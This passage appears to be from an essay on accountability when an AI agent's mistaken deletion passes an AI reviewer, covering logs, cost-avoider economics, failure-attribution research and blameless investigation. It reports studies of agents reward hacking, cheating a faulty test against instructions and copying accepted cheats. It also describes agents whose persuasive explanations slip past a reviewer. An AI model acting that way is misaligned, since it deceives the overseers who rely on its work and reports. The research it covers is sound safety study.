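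The hardest objection is that companies will write logs to deflect blame. Vendor A's agent could record "approved by independent reviewer" next to every action, and the company could list an employee as the owner of approvals that the employee never saw. A detailed log would then make responsibility laundering more convincing. To reduce this risk, logs should contain observations, such as "last write 01:58", instead of conclusions, such as "verified unused". Each party should also record its own part, so that Vendor B logs what arrived, the storage system logs what ran, and the company keeps copies of both.

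Honest records can also hurt the company that keeps them. The company might lose a case because of the entry about the inspection feature, so its lawyers may prefer a less detailed log. Courts and legislators can change that incentive by penalizing companies that don't provide evidence. The EU's new product liability rules, for example, presume that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence. Without such a rule, the customer's best protection is a contract that specifies the log's fields before anyone knows which side the records will hurt.

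## Getting the correction to the party that can act on it

An award of damages settles only who pays for a loss, and that party often can't prevent the next one. Under joint and several liability, for example, Vendor B might end up paying the customer the whole $1,000,000. But Vendor B can't change how Vendor A's agent labels volumes, or how long the company's storage system keeps deleted data, so the agent could propose the same kind of deletion next month.

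### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost, pay for the loss. That party then has a reason to act whenever prevention is worth the money.

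Suppose the company's agent proposes 2,000 deletions a year and, as in the earlier examples, one in 10,000 destroys a volume in use at a cost of $1,000,000. Suppose also that the reviewer catches none of these harmful deletions because it sees only the agent's label. The expected loss is one volume every five years, or $200,000 a year. The costs and percentages below are also assumptions.

| Fix | Who can make it | Cost per year | Share of loss prevented | Loss prevented per year | Net benefit |
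|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the agent to check before calling a volume unused | Vendor A | $300,000 | 60% | $120,000 | −$180,000 |
| Show the reviewer the volume's contents and usage log | The company, using Vendor B's inspection feature | $5,200 | 80% | $160,000 | $154,800 |
| Let the agent delete only volumes it created | The company | $40,000 | 90% | $180,000 | $140,000 |
| Keep deleted volumes recoverable for 30 days | The company | $8,000 | 95% | $190,000 | $182,000 |

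The company is the cheapest cost avoider on these figures, and the recovery period is its best single fix. An application fails quickly when it loses a volume it is using, so somebody would probably restore the volume before the period ends. The recovery period helps less with records that nobody opens for a year.

The benefits overlap, so the company can't add them up. With a recovery period in place, the remaining expected loss is $10,000 a year. If inspection still prevented 80% of that loss, it would save $8,000 at a cost of $5,200 and be worth adding. Narrowing the agent's permissions would save $9,000 but cost $40,000, mostly because staff would have to delete other volumes by hand.

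The table counts only one customer, which is why retraining looks like a waste of money. If Vendor A has 100 similar customers, spending $300,000 on retraining prevents $12 million of losses a year. Even if all 100 had added a recovery period, retraining would prevent $600,000 a year. Vendor A can make that calculation only if its customers tell it about their losses.

A liability cap can remove most of the company's reason to act. If its contract with the customer limits each payment to $50,000, the company's own expected cost is $10,000 a year. The recovery period then saves the company $9,500 and costs $8,000. The net benefit falls from $182,000 to $1,500, so the company can easily put off the change until next year.

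When nobody can tell who the cheapest cost avoider is, Calabresi favors placing the loss on whoever can most easily get the others to act. Here that is also the company, which has contracts with both vendors and can make renewal conditional on a fix.

### Finding the agent at fault automatically

A company with thousands of agent sessions can't pay people to read every log, so researchers have tested whether language models can identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

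The best method for naming the agent gave a language model the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the decisive step showed the model one step at a time and was right only 14.2% of the time.

Results in 2026 are much better. The method in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used earlier results, then traces how a mistake spread. With its best model, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%, among the highest results of the year. Long logs remain difficult. On the 58 failures from a hand-built system, some more than 100 steps long, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identified the right agent 74.1% of the time but the right step only 32.8%.

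Much higher scores usually come from artificial failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the right step in 90.9% of cases where researchers had inserted an error into a working run, but in only 27.1% of a set of natural failures. On kinds of agent software missing from its training data, their method did no better overall than always naming the last step.

At the rates Deng and colleagues report, a company using their method on ten incidents should expect to blame the wrong agent in about three and the wrong step in about five. Naming the right agent may not help much if the step is wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a model that picked the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built system's failures but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. A vendor given such a report could spend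 weeks fixing something that worked.

Some failures have no single decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 596 failures by customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step by replaying the task in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up. Experts also disagree about which steps cause a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the steps they thought had caused 289 failures, and all three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that any of them had marked.

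For approvals, the definition of a decisive step causes a more serious problem. In the storage example, both systems made a mistake, and Who&When's rule picks the agent's because it came first. Naagarajan and Streif look for the point of no return, which is the deletion. Neither rule picks the approval, so a perfectly accurate tool could clear Vendor B every time. It would also miss the manager who left the inspection feature off months earlier, because that decision is not a step in the log.

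Examining what each agent did with the information it received gives a fairer picture. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) presents a method for determining whether an agent introduced an error, passed on someone else's or repaired one. One of its categories is adopting a claim without verifying it, which is what Vendor B's reviewer did with the word "unused". The method still ends by identifying one culprit, but an investigator can read the intermediate findings.

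A finished log also can't separate a cause from something that happened at the same time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators should restore the agent to a saved point, change one thing and let it continue. But a restored copy may not reproduce the original run. They restored copies of 24 saved states in a test where tools sometimes failed at random. The copies always agreed with one another, but at the higher failure rate 20 of the 24 differed from the original run because the saved state left out the position of the random-number generator. Saving that position fixed the problem. An expert who replays the deletion should therefore first confirm that an unchanged replay matches what happened.

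Automated attribution is accurate enough to suggest where to look first, but not to decide who pays $1,000,000. Zhang and colleagues found that even their early methods were better at showing which agent failed most often across many incidents than at explaining a single incident. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposed design for settling disputes over agents' work, would bar any significant payment based on evidence weaker than a standard the parties had agreed on in advance. A language model's opinion would be one piece of evidence among several.

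### Why a refusal does not correct the agent

If Vendor B's reviewer had refused the deletion, the volume would have survived. The refusal might have changed what Vendor A's agent did for the rest of that session, but it would not have changed the underlying model. The next session would start with the same tendency to call volumes unused, as would sessions at Vendor A's other customers. Vendor A might never hear about the refusal, which would be recorded in the company's log.

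A refused action can also prompt other agents to try something similar. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

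Most of the experiments used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of these agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work, with each entry marked accepted or rejected. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests, as one explanation, that the record showed them a method that worked, while every honest solution failed the faulty test. Agents also cheated more when they read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without any example to copy, 30 of 68 agents that read this cheated, compared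 with 4 of 68 that did not.

Vaid measured how teammates reacted to a cheat but did not measure how the refused agent behaved afterwards, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. A deployer would have to test its own agents to know whether refusals spread bad ideas among them.

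Some of Vaid's results suggest that after refusing a request, a company should keep it in the audit log but out of the material its agents read, and tell the agents what was wrong before any of them gets a similar request approved. When one cheat appeared in the record without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate, naming the fault and the rule, reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to two. Warnings worked much less well once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops the spread.

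Starting a new session may help too. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on their next problem 70% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had seen no cheat.

### A procedure for the company

The company is in the best position to lead the correction, since it deals with the customer and both vendors. It should first suspend the agent's permission to delete volumes and stop anything from writing to the disk in case the records are recoverable.

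Next, it should preserve the approval record and related logs before routine deletion removes them. It should also ask both vendors in writing to keep the versions of the agent and reviewer that ran, and any saved state an expert would need for a replay.

The company should then notify the maker of every component, even if that maker seems blameless. Vendor A may not know that the reviewer couldn't see the volume, and Vendor B may not know how the agent arrived at "unused". Both should receive the same timeline, with the customer's data removed, and should say whether they can reproduce the failure and whether other customers face the same risk. If both products run on the same underlying model, its developer needs the timeline too.

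Separate repairs may not fix the shared cause, which is that both systems relied on a label nobody had checked. If Vendor A makes its agent write fuller summaries and Vendor B makes its reviewer reject short ones, the reviewer may approve a longer summary based on the same label. A better correction is to replace the label with a fact from the storage system, such as the time of the last write. The company should also ask why its manager left the inspection feature off. If the reason was cost or privacy, other managers have probably made the same choice.

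After the repairs, the company should test the agent and the reviewer together, because improving one can make the pair less reliable. Suppose the agent used to mislabel one volume in 10,000 and the reviewer missed 10% of those mistakes, so the pair wrongly deleted one volume in 100,000. Retraining halves the agent's mistakes but also makes its explanations more persuasive, so the reviewer now misses 30%. The rate of wrongful deletions rises to 1.5 in 100,000, even though Vendor A can truthfully report that its agent improved.

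The tests should include the original request, variations on it, and enough sound requests to measure the reviewer's false-alarm rate. If the reviewer stops all 300 bad deletions in a representative sample, the company can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. With a sample of only 30, the miss rate could still be nearly 10% even if the reviewer stops them all.

The company should tell the customer what happened without waiting for the tests. The customer needs to know which records are gone, whether anyone can restore them, which legal entities supplied the agent and the reviewer, and who at the company can settle a claim. If the records contained personal data covered by EU law, their accidental destruction may also count as a data breach. The organization responsible for the data generally has to report a breach to a regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely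 to put people at risk.

### Investigating without blame

Aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who pays for it. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

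The same approach could help with AI approvals. A storage manager who expects to be fired will say as little as possible about why the inspection feature was off, which may be what the company most needs to know. The approach may also make engineers at the two vendors more willing to admit they had seen false labels before.

But blame-free investigation does not compensate the customer, and a vendor that never had to pay for losses would have less reason to fund the fixes. Aviation still has liability: on international flights, airlines must compensate the families of passengers killed in an accident without proof of fault, up to a set limit. Aviation investigators also have legal powers to obtain evidence, whereas METR needed OpenAI's agreement to get access. If a company controls the investigation and promises that nobody will be blamed, the customer may learn very little.

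A workable compromise is for the company to promise not to discipline employees for mistakes they report honestly, except for deliberate harm or altering a log, and still give the customer the approval record. The company can't promise that the customer's lawyers will never obtain the interview notes. In aviation, that kind of protection comes from legislation, and AI investigations don't yet have anything similar. Until they do, investigators should put the facts and their opinions about fault in separate documents, so that a dispute over the opinions doesn't delay the customer's access to the facts.
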